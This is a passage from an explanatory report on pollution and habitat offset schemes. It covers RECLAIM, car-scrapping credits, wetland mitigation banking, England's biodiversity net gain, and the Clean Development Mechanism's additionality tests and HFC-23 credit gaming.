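The credits could also overstate the regional reduction. If a pre-1972 car had only one year of driving left, scrapping it prevented about 114 pounds of VOC, but the company received credits for 285 pounds. Critics claimed that many of the cars could barely reach the scrapyard and that their owners would soon have given them up anyway.

Scrapping a car also didn't always take its engine off the road. A district inspector found that the engine from a scrapped Volkswagen had gone into another car. The district had required scrapyards to destroy engine blocks to prevent this, but it relaxed the requirement in September 1995, partly because classic car enthusiasts wanted the blocks for restoration, according to South Coast AQMD (1996). The later rule let scrapyards instead pour sand into two cylinders and run the engine until it seized. In *Disapproval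 of California Air Plan Revisions, South Coast Air Quality Management District*, EPA objected that the requirement to destroy engines was not sufficiently enforceable under federal law. Razon also quotes a 1999 letter in which EPA complained that the rule didn't "lead to old car emissions being taken out of the air".

The critics probably exaggerated when they suggested that most of the cars were about to leave the road. Survey data from Californian scrapping programmes indicate that most were not, although the scrapped cars were in worse condition than others of the same age and were driven fewer miles. This is adverse selection again, because the district credited every car in an age group with the same mileage and emissions. The programmes still reduced emissions under nearly all the assumptions that the researchers tried.

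By 2008, employers were instead using all the credits from Rule 1610 to comply with a rule on pollution from their workers' commuting (South Coast AQMD, 2008). South Coast AQMD's *Old Vehicle Scrapping* still describes that use. This use suits the credits much better than the earlier one, because commuters' exhaust is spread across the region in much the same way as the exhaust from the scrapped cars.

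### RECLAIM's generous cap

Under RECLAIM, the district gave every plant a free allocation of allowances based on its past activity, shrank the allocations each year, and let plants trade, so the program didn't need a baseline for each reduction. The district planned to cut NOx by 70% between 1994 and 2003. But EPA's 2002 review of the market put total allocations at roughly 40 to 60% above actual emissions in the first two years.

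The district wanted to leave room for industry to recover from a recession. EPA could find no economic analysis that justified so much room, and the region's output had grown by only about 13% since the program began. Because they had spare allowances, most plants had little reason to pay for controls. Moore (2011), in *RECLAIM*, quotes a newspaper report from near the end of the first decade that businesses were supposed to eliminate about 13,000 tons a year but had eliminated only 4,144, a cut of 16%.

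The surplus was mostly gone by 2000, when California ran short of electricity. Old gas-fired power stations in the basin ran far more than usual and had to buy allowances for the extra NOx. Allowance prices soared, and some power stations emitted more than their allowances covered. They couldn't reduce emissions quickly because controls take years to install, and cheap allowances in earlier years had encouraged them to put off that work. In 2001 the district took the large power producers out of the general market and ordered them to install controls.

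The same demand also affected the separate market in emission reduction credits, which new and expanding plants use. Nadler and Nakamura (2002) report in *White Paper on Modernization of Emission Reduction Credit System* that power stations accounted for most of a sharp rise in purchases in 2001. Credits for coarse particles became so scarce that some power companies instead paid the district $25,000 for each pound of daily emissions covered by its own reserve.

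The cap remained contentious. In December 2015, the district's board rejected the schedule of NOx cuts its staff recommended and chose a much slower one that industry favoured, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. In 2017 the district decided to phase out RECLAIM and return its plants to direct limits on each type of equipment. A market can hold emissions below a cap, but officials still have to set the cap, and the firms that receive the allowances have an incentive to lobby for a high one.

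### Did trading create local concentrations?

To find out whether RECLAIM moved pollution into poor neighbourhoods, researchers need to estimate what the same plants would have emitted under ordinary rules. In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (2012), Fowlie, Holland and Mansur matched each RECLAIM facility with similar facilities elsewhere in California. Those facilities were also in areas that violated federal air standards, so they faced strict regulation but were not part of this market. If a Los Angeles glass factory cut its NOx emissions by 50 tons while similar factories elsewhere cut theirs by 30, the researchers would attribute the 20-ton difference to RECLAIM.

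Fowlie and colleagues estimated that average emissions at RECLAIM facilities fell by 20% relative to matched facilities under ordinary regulation elsewhere. EPA judged that the market reduced emissions more slowly than the rules it replaced would have, but it was comparing RECLAIM with what those rules were supposed to achieve, while Fowlie and colleagues compared it with what regulators elsewhere actually achieved. RECLAIM could therefore miss its own target by a wide margin and still do better than ordinary regulation. The 20% estimate assumes that, without RECLAIM, emissions at the Los Angeles facilities would have changed as they did at the matched ones. That might not hold, because the dirtier air in Los Angeles might have led the district to impose stricter rules than others did.

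Fowlie and colleagues then tested whether the effect varied with the income and race of the people living around each plant. They found no evidence that plants in poor or minority neighbourhoods emitted more than they would have under ordinary rules. This comparison measures the effect of trading, not the total pollution in each neighbourhood. If one neighbourhood has five plants and another has one, an equal percentage cut at every plant still leaves the first with far more pollution. The study also covers only NOx, so it can't settle the argument about benzene at the tanker terminals.

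The test counted people as exposed if they lived within a circle around the plant, but the wind may carry a harbour plant's NOx over the houses next door and into a suburb twenty miles inland. Corbett Grainger and Thanicha Ruangmas therefore took the same emissions data and modelled how the pollution dispersed to work out who would breathe it. They found limited evidence of differences between groups, where the earlier study had found none. The method matters because a plant's neighbours and the people downwind of it may have quite different incomes.

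Some researchers doubt that trading between factories can have much effect on local concentrations of toxic pollution, because most of it comes from traffic. A study discussed by the Center for Progressive Reform gives the example of an industrial part of Los Angeles where factories account for about 10% of the cancer risk from air pollution. If the factories' toxic emissions fell by 20%, the overall risk would fall by only about 2%, and a 20% increase would raise it by about the same amount. But these figures are averages for the whole district, and they don't show how much the risk would change for a family living beside a tanker terminal.

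### The exposure gap under California's carbon market

The problem of place also applies to carbon trading, because plants that burn fuel emit soot and NOx as well as carbon dioxide. If a refinery buys carbon allowances instead of burning less fuel, its neighbours keep breathing the soot and NOx.

California's carbon market began in 2013. A 2018 study by Lara Cushing and colleagues found that pollution from regulated plants had risen in many poor and non-white neighbourhoods during the first three years. Activists took this as confirmation that trading harmed those neighbourhoods. According to the Greenlining Institute's *The Biggest Fight Over Cap and Trade Isn’t About What You Think*, Cushing was more cautious. The economy was booming, and gas-fired power stations were running harder after the San Onofre nuclear plant shut down, so pollution might have risen even without the carbon market.

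Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, tried to isolate the market's effect. They estimate that it lowered emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and NOx from a sample of industrial facilities by 3 to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017. They then used a dispersal model to calculate how much of this pollution reached disadvantaged communities and how much reached others. They found that the gap between the two had been widening before 2013 and narrowed afterwards. They stress that they could detect this only by modelling where the pollution went.

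This is better evidence about cause than the 2018 study, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The estimates are for a sample of industrial facilities, while Cushing pointed to power stations as a possible source of the increase. The gap between two groups of communities is also an average, so it can narrow while pollution rises around one refinery that buys credits instead of cutting its emissions. And a carbon market whose cap forces large cuts across the state can improve the air in most places despite the trades, so its results are weak evidence about an offset rule that requires no overall fall.

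### Zones, ratios and purchase limits

Total damage can rise while total emissions stay level. A hypothetical region has a crowded harbour, where each ton of pollution does $50,000 of health damage, and a thinly populated inland zone, where a ton does $10,000. Each zone emits 100 tons a year, so the annual damage is $5 million at the harbour and $1 million inland.

A harbour plant wants to emit another 40 tons. Inland plants can sell credits for 60 tons of real cuts, and other harbour plants can sell 10, but the inland credits are cheaper. If the buyer takes 40 inland credits, the region still emits 200 tons. Damage rises to $7 million at the harbour and falls to $0.6 million inland, so the total rises from $6 million to $7.6 million even though every credit was genuine.

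Regulators' main remedies are to split the region into trading zones, require more credits for trades that move pollution towards people, or limit how many outside credits a plant may use. The table applies each remedy to the same buyer and sellers.

| Rule | New emissions at the harbour plant | Net change at the harbour | Change in the region's tons | Change in total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
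| One regional market | 40 tons | +40 | 0 | +$1.6 million |
| Separate zones | 10 tons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five inland credits per harbour ton | 22 tons | +12 | −48 | 0 |
| No more than 10 inland credits | 20 tons | +10 | 0 | +$0.4 million |

Separate zones protect the harbour best, but they shrink the supply from 70 credits to 10. RECLAIM used a less strict version, with a coastal and an inland zone. New and expanding plants on the coast couldn't buy inland allowances, while inland plants could buy from either zone because the sea breeze carries coastal pollution inland. Zones this large can't keep pollution from gathering around one terminal, but smaller zones would have very few sellers.

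Small markets are also easy to corner, and they can easily run out of credits for sale. Nadler and Nakamura counted the coastal credits for new plants separately and found that owners were unlikely to sell a significant portion of them, mostly because they were keeping the credits for their own expansion. The remaining supply was approaching low levels for most pollutants. If a regulator divides such a market further, a zone may have credits but none for sale.

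Ratios let plants buy credits from anywhere in the region, but a harbour plant needs several inland credits for each ton it emits. At five to one, all 60 inland credits cover only 12 tons at the harbour, and the 10 local credits bring the total to 22 tons. People at the harbour are still exposed to 12 more tons, because the ratio balances their loss against a gain for people inland. The ratio also works in reverse, so a harbour plant that cuts one ton could sell an inland plant the right to emit five. Total damage would stay level while total emissions rose, so a regulator who wants to keep both from rising would have to set trades in that direction at one for one.

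The right ratio depends on winds and where people live, so the regulator needs a dispersal model and has to update it. Firms are reluctant to buy credits whose value may change with the next update, which shrinks the market again.

A purchase limit is easier to run. In the table, a limit of 10 inland credits halves the harbour plant's expansion and removes three-quarters of the added damage. By the time of its May 1997 amendment, Rule 1610 had a limit based on health risk. According to AVAQMD's text, a plant that used car credits in place of controls had to show that the extra cancer risk was no greater than 1 in 100,000, and it had to count any reduction in risk that the controls would have achieved. This addresses the tanker problem directly, but it excludes some of the buyers who would save most from trading. The test also applies to one plant at a time, so ten neighbouring plants that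 each stayed just within the limit could together add a risk of almost 1 in 10,000 for the people living among them.

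## Wetland and habitat banks and the problem of delay

Schemes that offset damage to land have a problem of timing as well as place. A restored marsh may need decades to do what an old one does. Most pollution credits avoid this delay because a factory can stop polluting in a day.

The oldest large scheme is in the United States. By the 1980s, the lower 48 states had about 53% of the wetland area they had two centuries earlier. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit, usually from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, to dump soil or sand in most wetlands. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush adopted "no net loss" of wetlands as a goal. A developer must first avoid damaging wetlands, then minimise the damage it can't avoid, and finally compensate for the rest. The federal regulation *General compensatory mitigation requirements* (eCFR) describes the purpose of this last step as offsetting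 unavoidable losses.

The Corps and EPA set common standards for compensation in the Federal Register's *Compensatory Mitigation for Losses of Aquatic Resources* (2008). A developer can compensate in three ways:

- Mitigation bank: the developer buys credits from a company or agency that restores a large wetland in the same region.
- In-lieu fee: the developer pays into a fund, whose managers pool the money from many permits and restore wetlands later.
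- The developer's own project: the developer restores or creates a wetland itself, or hires somebody to do it.

Under the first two, legal responsibility passes to the bank or fund once the developer has secured the credits. The developer can then build, and it owes nothing more if the restoration fails.

A credit can represent an acre of wetland or one unit of a score for how well a wetland works. Suppose a bank restores 100 acres of damaged swamp, raising the score from 0.4 to 0.8 per acre. The bank earns 40 credits, which could let a developer fill 40 acres of wetland in perfect condition. The total score stays the same, but the region has 40 fewer acres of wetland.

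### Selling credits before the wetland works

A bank has to buy land, dig channels and plant vegetation before it has a restored wetland. Aronoff and Rafey (2023), in *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, found that Florida banks with cost records had spent an average of $5.3 million each. If sponsors could sell no credits until the wetland matured, few could finance a bank.

Regulators let mitigation banks sell some credits early. Under the eCFR's *Mitigation banks and in-lieu fee programs*, a bank may sell an initial share once the Army Corps of Engineers has approved its plan and the sponsor has secured the site and provided financial guarantees. The sponsor doesn't have to start work until the first full growing season after the first sale, so a developer can fill a marsh before the sponsor begins restoring its replacement.

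The Corps releases the other credits as the bank reaches milestones, and it should hold back a "significant share" until the site fully meets its ecological standards. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Schedule of Credit Availability Tidal Wetland Banks* releases 15% of the credits when the sponsor finishes construction and planting, 20% when the site meets its year-two standards, 20% when it meets its year-three standards, and 30% at a later step. At least 55% can therefore be on sale by year three.

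The table shows a hypothetical bank of 100 credits with a similar schedule, assuming that the wetland recovers steadily over 20 years and that developers use each credit as soon as the Corps releases it.

| Year | Milestone | Credits used | Function restored | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plan approved | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | Construction finished | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | Year-two standards met | 50 | 10 | 40 |
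| 3 | Year-three standards met | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| 5 | Final standards met | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | None | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | None | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The bank meets every standard and eventually replaces everything the developers destroyed. But over the 20 years, the region loses about 735 credit-years of wetland function, equivalent to going without the whole site for more than seven years. The shortfall can grow while the bank passes its inspections because young plants can meet a standard for plant cover long before the soil functions properly.

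Real banks often sell more slowly. In Florida, regulators typically released 15% of a bank's credits every three years, so releasing them all would take about 18 years. Aronoff and Rafey also found that banks kept about half of their credits in reserve on average. Early sales therefore cause less harm there than under the hypothetical schedule.

The share of credits that a bank should be allowed to sell early has been in dispute for decades. Draft federal guidance gave 15% as an example, but the final version in the Federal Register (1995) dropped the figure and left the decision to officials in each case. In 2019, the Corps issued guidance intended to put more credits on sale soon after construction. According to The Waterways Journal, the Corps expected this to make prices more competitive. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Nontidal Wetland and Stream Mitigation Bank/In-Lieu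 Fee Credit Release Schedule for Maryland* (2023) includes an optional faster schedule for projects that officials think are very likely to succeed.

More recent Corps memos, by contrast, direct staff to treat credit releases as their main tool for managing risk and to hold more credits for the later stages, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *New Corps Memos on Timelines for Reviewing Mitigation Banks are a Game-Changer*.

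The credits held back matter because the Corps can't recall the ones already sold, and under the regulation a credit's value can't change after its sale. If a bank falls behind, officials can suspend sales, cancel unsold credits or use the financial guarantees to pay for repairs. Suppose a 100-credit bank has sold 70 credits when it becomes clear that the site will never be worth more than 60. The Corps can cancel the other 30, but developers have already destroyed 10 credits' worth of wetland that will go unreplaced unless the guarantees pay for more wetland.

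In-lieu fee programmes can have a longer delay. US federal regulations (eCFR) let them sell a limited number of "advance credits" before choosing a site. They must then buy land and finish the initial work by the third full growing season after the first such sale in an area, unless an official extends the deadline.

### How far restored wetlands recover

Before the 2008 rule, most developers carried out their own compensation. The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) reviewed the results, drawing on government data, the scientific literature and projects in Florida, Illinois and southern California.

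The committee concluded that the programme was not meeting the goal of no net loss of wetland functions, though it couldn't estimate the size of the shortfall. Between 1993 and 2000, the Corps allowed developers to fill about 24,000 acres of wetland a year and required about 42,000 acres of compensation. If each compensation acre functioned as well as a filled acre, 57% of the required acres would have been enough to replace what was lost. But the Corps's data didn't show how much of the required wetland existed or what functions the filled wetlands had performed. Other studies showed that developers often failed to start their compensation projects or to meet the permit conditions.

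Permits seldom required monitoring for more than five years, while some sites needed up to 20 years to reach their goals. The tests also led many developers to dig permanently flooded ponds, even where the area needed seasonal marsh, because they worried that a marsh that dried out for part of the year might not count as a wetland. The committee advised developers to avoid fens and bogs because nobody knew how to restore them effectively.

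According to the same report, the country as a whole lost about 58,500 acres of wetland a year between 1986 and 1997, 23% of the rate in the previous decade. Permits may have contributed, but much of the improvement came from a steep fall in losses to farming, and the causes couldn't be separated with the available data.

Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems*, measured recovery by combining 124 studies that compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 reference wetlands, most of them nearby. For each measurement, such as the number of plant species or the carbon in the soil, they calculated the ratio of the restored site's value to the reference value, then grouped the ratios by the age of the restoration.

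Water levels and flooding appeared to recover almost immediately. Populations of birds, fish and other vertebrates took about five years to resemble those in the reference wetlands, and plants took about 30 years. Soil recovered most slowly. After 20 years, restored wetlands still stored about 50% less carbon than the reference wetlands.

On average, plant and animal communities reached 77% of the reference level, while the chemical processes in the soil reached 74% after 50 to 100 years. The figures for the oldest sites are weak because the biological data at 100 years come from three wetlands and the soil figure comes from seven. The young and old sites were also different wetlands, so part of the gap may reflect cruder restoration methods in earlier decades. The data don't show whether the old sites were still recovering slowly or had settled into a permanently different state.

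Recovery also varied widely around these averages. Wetlands recovered faster if they were larger than 100 hectares, in a warm climate, or connected to rivers or tides. Those in inland hollows or cold regions had still not fully recovered after 50 years. Meli, Rey Benayas and colleagues (2014) combined 70 studies in *Restoration Enhances Wetland Biodiversity and Ecosystem Service Supply, but Results Are Context-Dependent* and likewise concluded that restoration helps but that its success depends on the setting. A regulator can allow for incomplete recovery by awarding fewer credits per acre, but it must predict the shortfall correctly before the developer builds.

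### What a time multiplier can repair

The time multiplier in the first section assumes that the replacement does nothing for several years and then works perfectly. Wetlands recover gradually, so they need a different formula.

Suppose a developer permanently destroys one acre, and a replacement acre recovers steadily from nothing to full function over T years. Let d again be the yearly discount rate. The destroyed acre is worth 1/d over all future years. The replacement is worth (1 − e^(−dT)) / (d²T). Dividing the first by the second gives the number of replacement acres needed per acre lost:

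multiplier = dT / (1 − e^(−dT))

With a recovery time of 20 years and a discount rate of 5%, dT equals 1 and the multiplier is about 1.58. A developer who fills 10 acres must therefore restore 15.8. If the new wetland recovers to only 75% of full function, the requirement rises to 21.1 acres.

The larger wetland matches the function of the lost one after about 13 years and makes up the accumulated shortfall after about 27. As with carbon dioxide, the later surplus can repair a harm that builds up, such as nitrogen collecting in a lake. A higher discount rate, which puts less weight on the future, calls for a bigger replacement because the benefits arrive late. At a rate of zero, the formula gives no extra acres.

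A multiplier can't make up for a loss that becomes irreversible during the wait. Suppose the filled marsh was the only breeding place of a frog that lives for four years, and the new marsh becomes suitable in year ten. By then every frog is dead, so making the new marsh ten times larger wouldn't help. To prevent this, either the replacement has to work before the developer destroys the original, or the regulator has to refuse the permit. The National Research Council recommended that compensation be in place by the time the damage begins, and preferably earlier.

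### Florida's banks and the cost of floods

Trading can also move wetlands away from the people they protect. Aronoff and Rafey studied this in Florida, where state law has provided for wetland banks since 1994. Developers may buy credits only from banks in the same hydrological region, but these regions average more than a million acres. The official score for a wetland measures its ecological condition but not the flood protection it gives nearby buildings.

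The researchers assembled a record of the state's wetland credit trades from 1995 to 2018, with prices mostly from a private broker. They used the way development responded to credit prices to estimate how much developers would pay to build on wetlands. They inferred the cost of creating a bank from where and when companies opened one, because the accounts of existing banks don't cover sites that were too expensive to restore.

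To estimate flood damage, the study compared insurance claims in local watersheds that had gained or lost different amounts of wetland. It counted only claims on buildings that stood in 1995. Otherwise, a new house on a filled marsh would add claims because it stood in a wet place, even if the marsh had protected no other buildings. The study also controlled for earlier claims, officially mapped flood risk and other construction in the area.

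Development moved wetlands from towns to the countryside. Buildings and roads already covered about a third of the land in the median watershed where developers filled a lot of wetland, compared with 3% in the median watershed with a bank.

From 1995 to 2020, trading produced private gains of about $2.4 billion compared with keeping the wetlands where they were. Building on them was worth about $2.85 billion to developers, and the banks cost about $440 million to create. But the lost flood protection was worth about $1.9 billion, which leaves a net gain of roughly $0.5 billion.

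The estimated net gain depends on discounting future flood damage at 5%. At 3%, the damage rises to $2.6 billion and exceeds the private gains. Insurance claims also leave out damage to uninsured buildings, and in 2015 only about 39% of Florida households in flood-risk zones had flood insurance. A few very high-risk watersheds account for much of the total damage, so errors there could change it considerably. An earlier national study implies flood damage in Florida more than ten times as large, which Aronoff and Rafey consider implausible. They also disclose that members of Aronoff's immediate family held investments in two Florida wetland banks during the study.

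The proposed remedy is a tax on each development equal to the flood damage it is expected to cause, with a matching subsidy for banks that reduce flooding. In the model, this cuts the damage to about $0.3 billion while keeping about $2.1 billion of the private gains. Developers would pay little tax at most sites. In the safest third of watersheds, filling one credit's worth of wetland causes at most $6,600 of flood damage, while the average credit costs $88,000. In the riskiest tenth, the damage is at least $792,000. A single statewide tax brings only about half of the improvement because it discourages harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. The estimates are based on a simplified version of how banks would respond and assume that none would enter or leave the market.

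The study assumes that the banks replace the lost ecological functions. If they deliver less than their credits claim, the current scheme is worse than the $0.5 billion figure suggests. MIT reports that the *American Economic Review* published the paper in May 2026.

### Credit for land that nobody clears

Restoring habitat is slow and expensive, so many schemes also give credits for protecting habitat that already exists. If somebody would otherwise have cleared a forest, protecting it prevents a loss. Its value therefore depends on a baseline of expected clearing, like the baselines behind many carbon projects. If a fraction p of the forest would disappear each year, protecting A hectares for T years saves

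A × [1 − (1 − p)^T]

Suppose a landowner protects 100 hectares of forest, and the regulator assumes that 2% of what remained would otherwise have disappeared each year. Over 20 years, that comes to about 33 hectares. The landowner sells credits for those 33 hectares, and a developer uses them to clear 33 hectares elsewhere.

The two sites had 133 hectares of forest at the start and have 100 afterwards. The regulator can still call this no net loss because the forecast without the deal was also 100 hectares, made up of the developer's 33 and the 67 that would have remained of the landowner's forest.

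The offset can turn an assumed decline into a real one. The forecast decline might not have happened if timber prices had fallen or a new government had banned clearing. But the developer clears its 33 hectares straight away, so that loss happens even if the forecast was wrong. Banning clearing would also reduce the number of hectares that could be credited to protection, which gives governments that rely on these credits a reason to delay a ban.

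Overestimating the rate of decline makes the result much worse. If the true rate was 0.2% a year, protection saved only about 4 hectares in 20 years, while the developer cleared 33. At 2%, the regulator must require about 3 protected hectares for each hectare cleared, but at 0.2% it must require about 25. Leakage would raise both ratios.

US wetland rules in the eCFR require officials to apply a higher ratio when a developer uses credits from preserved wetlands. That ratio accounts for the smaller gain from preservation, but it can't stop total wetland area from falling, because preserving existing wetlands adds no new area.

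New South Wales, Australia, relied heavily on protecting existing vegetation as an offset. Its policy aimed to prevent large-scale clearing of native vegetation unless the clearing maintained or improved the environment. In *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting* (2018), Gibbons and colleagues found that during the policy's first decade, developers and farmers received permission to clear 21,928 hectares, and landowners set aside 83,459 hectares as offsets. But 82% of the offset area was existing vegetation that earned credit for averted losses, and the policy had overestimated how quickly that vegetation would otherwise have been lost. The researchers calculated that the scheme would need 146 years to reach no net loss of area.

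The outlook for habitat quality was better, with gains predicted for most of the features assessors scored. But the scoring system let features that are easy to restore, such as young trees, make up for features that are hard to restore, such as old trees. An animal that nests in the hollows of old trees can't use a sapling, so a rising total score may hide a loss that will last a century or more.

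Results elsewhere are mixed. In *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (2019), zu Ermgassen and colleagues searched more than 15,000 English-language articles and found only 32 that reported ecological outcomes. About a third of the policies and individual offsets reported no net loss, mostly in wetlands. The most common explanation for success was a high ratio of offset area to damaged area.

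Even these successes are uncertain, because most of the studies measured area, which is a poor measure of how well a habitat works. None of the four forest studies showed that offsets had achieved no net loss, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. The review also found no evidence that offsets based on averted losses had achieved it. There are too few studies to show that such offsets never can, but governments have approved them on a large scale without evidence that they work.

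### England's biodiversity net gain

England measures losses against the habitat on a site before building starts, so a developer can't excuse a loss by arguing that nature was declining anyway. Under the Environment Act 2021, most developments must result in at least 10% more habitat value than there was before. The requirement took effect in February 2024 for larger developments and April 2024 for smaller ones.

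An official formula converts habitat into "biodiversity units" by multiplying its area by scores for its type, its condition and its importance in local plans. Developers should first try to create the units on their own site. They can also buy units from other landowners or, as a last resort, credits from the government. Habitat that counts towards the requirement generally has to last at least 30 years, while the buildings that replaced the old habitat may stand for much longer.

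The formula gives new habitat fewer units when the promise is riskier or slower:

- Delay: the units shrink by 3.5% for each year the habitat takes to reach its target condition. A ten-year wait multiplies them by 0.70 and a 30-year wait by 0.34.
- Difficulty: habitats that are easy to create keep their full value, while harder ones keep 67%, 33% or 10%.
- Distance: units keep their full value in the same council area or natural region, 75% in a neighbouring one and 50% farther away.

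For example, a developer destroys one hectare worth 8 units and so owes 8.8. A landowner in the neighbouring district offers to create the same type of habitat on bare ground worth no units. The work will take ten years and is moderately difficult, so each hectare earns 8 × 0.70 × 0.67 × 0.75, or about 2.8 units, and the developer must pay for about 3.1 hectares. If the landowner had created the habitat ten years earlier, the reduction for delay would not apply and about 2.2 hectares would be enough. Landowners therefore earn more units per hectare if they start before they have a buyer.

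The penalty for delay stops growing just after 30 years, at a multiplier of 0.32. A habitat that needs a century gets the same multiplier as one that needs 32 years, so for either the developer has to create about three times the area. Without this limit, a hundred-year wait would require about 35 times the area. The government keeps ancient woodland and other "irreplaceable" habitats outside the 10% calculation and requires separate compensation, recognising that no amount of extra area can replace them in a useful time.

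Early evaluations show that units can increase while green space shrinks. *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain using evidence from early-adopter jurisdictions in England* (zu Ermgassen et al., 2021) examined the plans that developers submitted to six councils that had introduced similar rules early. The plans would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34%. Developers made up for this by promising smaller areas of better habitat, often years later. About 95% of the units were to come from land within or beside the development, where the researchers doubted that councils could enforce the promises. Rampling and colleagues (2024) later estimated that 27% of all units in early-adopter councils were at high risk of non-compliance for this reason.

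Both studies looked at plans, so they can't show how much habitat developers eventually created. But if a developer destroys 8 units, and the at-risk 27% of the 8.8 replacement units calculated with the formula is never created, only about 6.4 units will replace the 8 destroyed. That is a loss of about 20% instead of the promised 10% gain.

The rule also exempts many developments. The original exemptions covered home extensions, projects that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat and 5 metres of hedgerow or similar features, and some small self-build schemes. In December 2025, the government announced a much broader exemption for sites of up to 0.2 hectares. It also said it would consult on exempting housing on previously developed land, on sites of up to 2.5 hectares. It wanted to reduce costs and delays for small builders, for whom an ecological survey can cost a lot relative to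 the habitat at stake. But a thousand exempt sites of 0.2 hectares would cover 200 hectares, and the rule would not require developers to replace any habitat they destroyed there.

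## International carbon credits and the problem of proving a reduction

Carbon credits largely avoid the problems of place and delay from the last two sections. But the buyer and the reduction may be on different continents, and most of the evidence that the reduction was additional comes from the seller.

The largest scheme of this kind is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments created in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The protocol limited emissions from industrialised countries but not from developing countries. When a project in a developing country avoids a tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas that causes the same warming, the UN issues it one credit. A firm or government in a capped country can buy the credit and emit a tonne more. According to *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025), the CDM will have generated 10.65 billion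 credits by 2030, enough to cover roughly what the United States and Europe together emitted in 2019.

Suppose a German power station buys 100 credits from a new dam in China that replaces coal power. If the dam exists only because of the credits, China emits 100 tonnes less, Germany emits 100 tonnes more, and the world total stays the same. If the owner would have built the dam anyway, the sale doesn't reduce China's emissions, and the world total rises by 100 tonnes. China had no cap under the protocol, so nobody there had to cut other emissions to compensate.

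### Three tests of additionality

A developer who wants credits writes a document that describes the project and argues that it is additional. The host country's government reviews the document first, then an accredited auditor hired by the developer, and finally the CDM's Executive Board. The argument for additionality usually relies on some combination of three tests.

Investment analysis compares the project's expected rate of return with a benchmark that investors would normally demand. The project passes if the return is below the benchmark without credits and above it with them.

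For example, a wind farm costs $100 million and will earn $13.8 million a year for 20 years, a return of about 12.5%. If the benchmark is 12%, the farm is worth building without credits and should fail the test. But suppose the developer forecasts slightly weaker winds and puts the income 5% too low, at $13.1 million. The return drops to about 11.7%, and another $1 million a year from credits raises it to almost 13%, so the farm passes as additional.

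An auditor can check the arithmetic in a developer's forecast but can't easily tell whether the developer believes it. The developer knows more about the project, having measured the wind, negotiated with the turbine maker and talked to the bank. Calel and colleagues point out that applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculation, and that even when the authorities had detailed figures, they couldn't verify the result.

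Barrier analysis covers obstacles other than low profit. A developer might argue that local banks won't lend for an unfamiliar technology, or that nobody in the region knows how to maintain it. The credits must help overcome the obstacle, and at least one alternative to the project must not face it. Such obstacles can be real, but nearly every large investment faces some, and the developer chooses which to describe.

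The common-practice test is a check on the other two tests. If many similar projects already exist in the region, the developer must explain why this one is different. The evidence is public, so the developer has less advantage over the auditor. But the rules left other CDM projects out of the comparison. In a region with 50 wind farms, of which 45 receive credits, only five would count as evidence that wind power is common. If the CDM had approved the 45 wrongly, the next farm would look unusual because of those errors.

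Even a project that honestly passes all three tests can receive too many credits, because the board also has to estimate how much the project reduced emissions. The CDM's most notorious failure happened this way.

### The waste gas that was worth more than the product

Manufacturers use the gas HCFC-22 in air conditioning, refrigeration and plastics. Making it also produces a small amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release unless a law or a payment gives them a reason to destroy it. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a tonne earned 11,700 credits.

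Burning HFC-23 was cheap. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites a cost of about $13.6 million to install an incinerator and $35,000 a year to run it. A factory that makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and 3% as much HFC-23, can earn about 7 million credits a year by destroying the 600 tonnes of waste gas. Averaged over ten years, each credit costs about 20 cents to produce. At $10 a credit, roughly the price in the years before the Kyoto targets took effect, the factory takes in $70 million a year.

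China, where most of the factories were, taxed this revenue at 65%, but the remaining $25 million would still have paid for the incinerator within a year. *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, put the profit from the credits at up to five times the profit from selling HCFC-22.

A factory could raise its credits in two ways: by making more HCFC-22 than customers wanted, or by running the process so that each tonne yielded more waste. Suppose the factory above would normally have made 12,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with 2% waste, releasing 240 tonnes of HFC-23. Destroying that amount justifies 2.8 million credits. The other 4.2 million come from gas that the factory made in order to burn it. That gas never reaches the air, but each credit still lets a buyer elsewhere emit the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. The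 surplus HCFC-22 is also a greenhouse gas, with 1,810 times the effect of carbon dioxide, and much of it eventually leaks from the equipment that contains it.

The board had tried to prevent this. Under the rules for most factories, creditable output couldn't exceed the highest annual output in a base period that ended in 2004. The creditable waste rate was the lower of 3% and the lowest rate in that period. Factories too new to have three years of records in the base period couldn't take part. But the UN had announced the programme in 2003, so managers had time to raise their output before the period closed. Earlier research that Munnings and colleagues cite found signs that they did.

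*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found from HCFC-22 factories' own monitoring data that they generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it than when they could. The CDM's rules also appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. The campaign group EIA (2010) noted that output at several factories matched the creditable amount every year, although it had been lower or more variable before. One factory cut production sharply, or stopped it, when it reached its annual credit limit. Growing demand for air conditioning could explain a rise in output alone. These patterns are stronger evidence that credits influenced production, because demand wouldn't fall just when a factory had used up its credits.

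### How the regulators responded

The board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010, after campaigners asked for a revision and the UN's technical panel confirmed that the method had major loopholes (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). The revised method assumed a waste rate of only 1%. The factory in the example could then earn at most 2.3 million credits a year, less than the real reduction of 2.8 million. At $10 each, those credits would still bring in $23 million before tax, so the factory would have a strong reason to keep the incinerator running.

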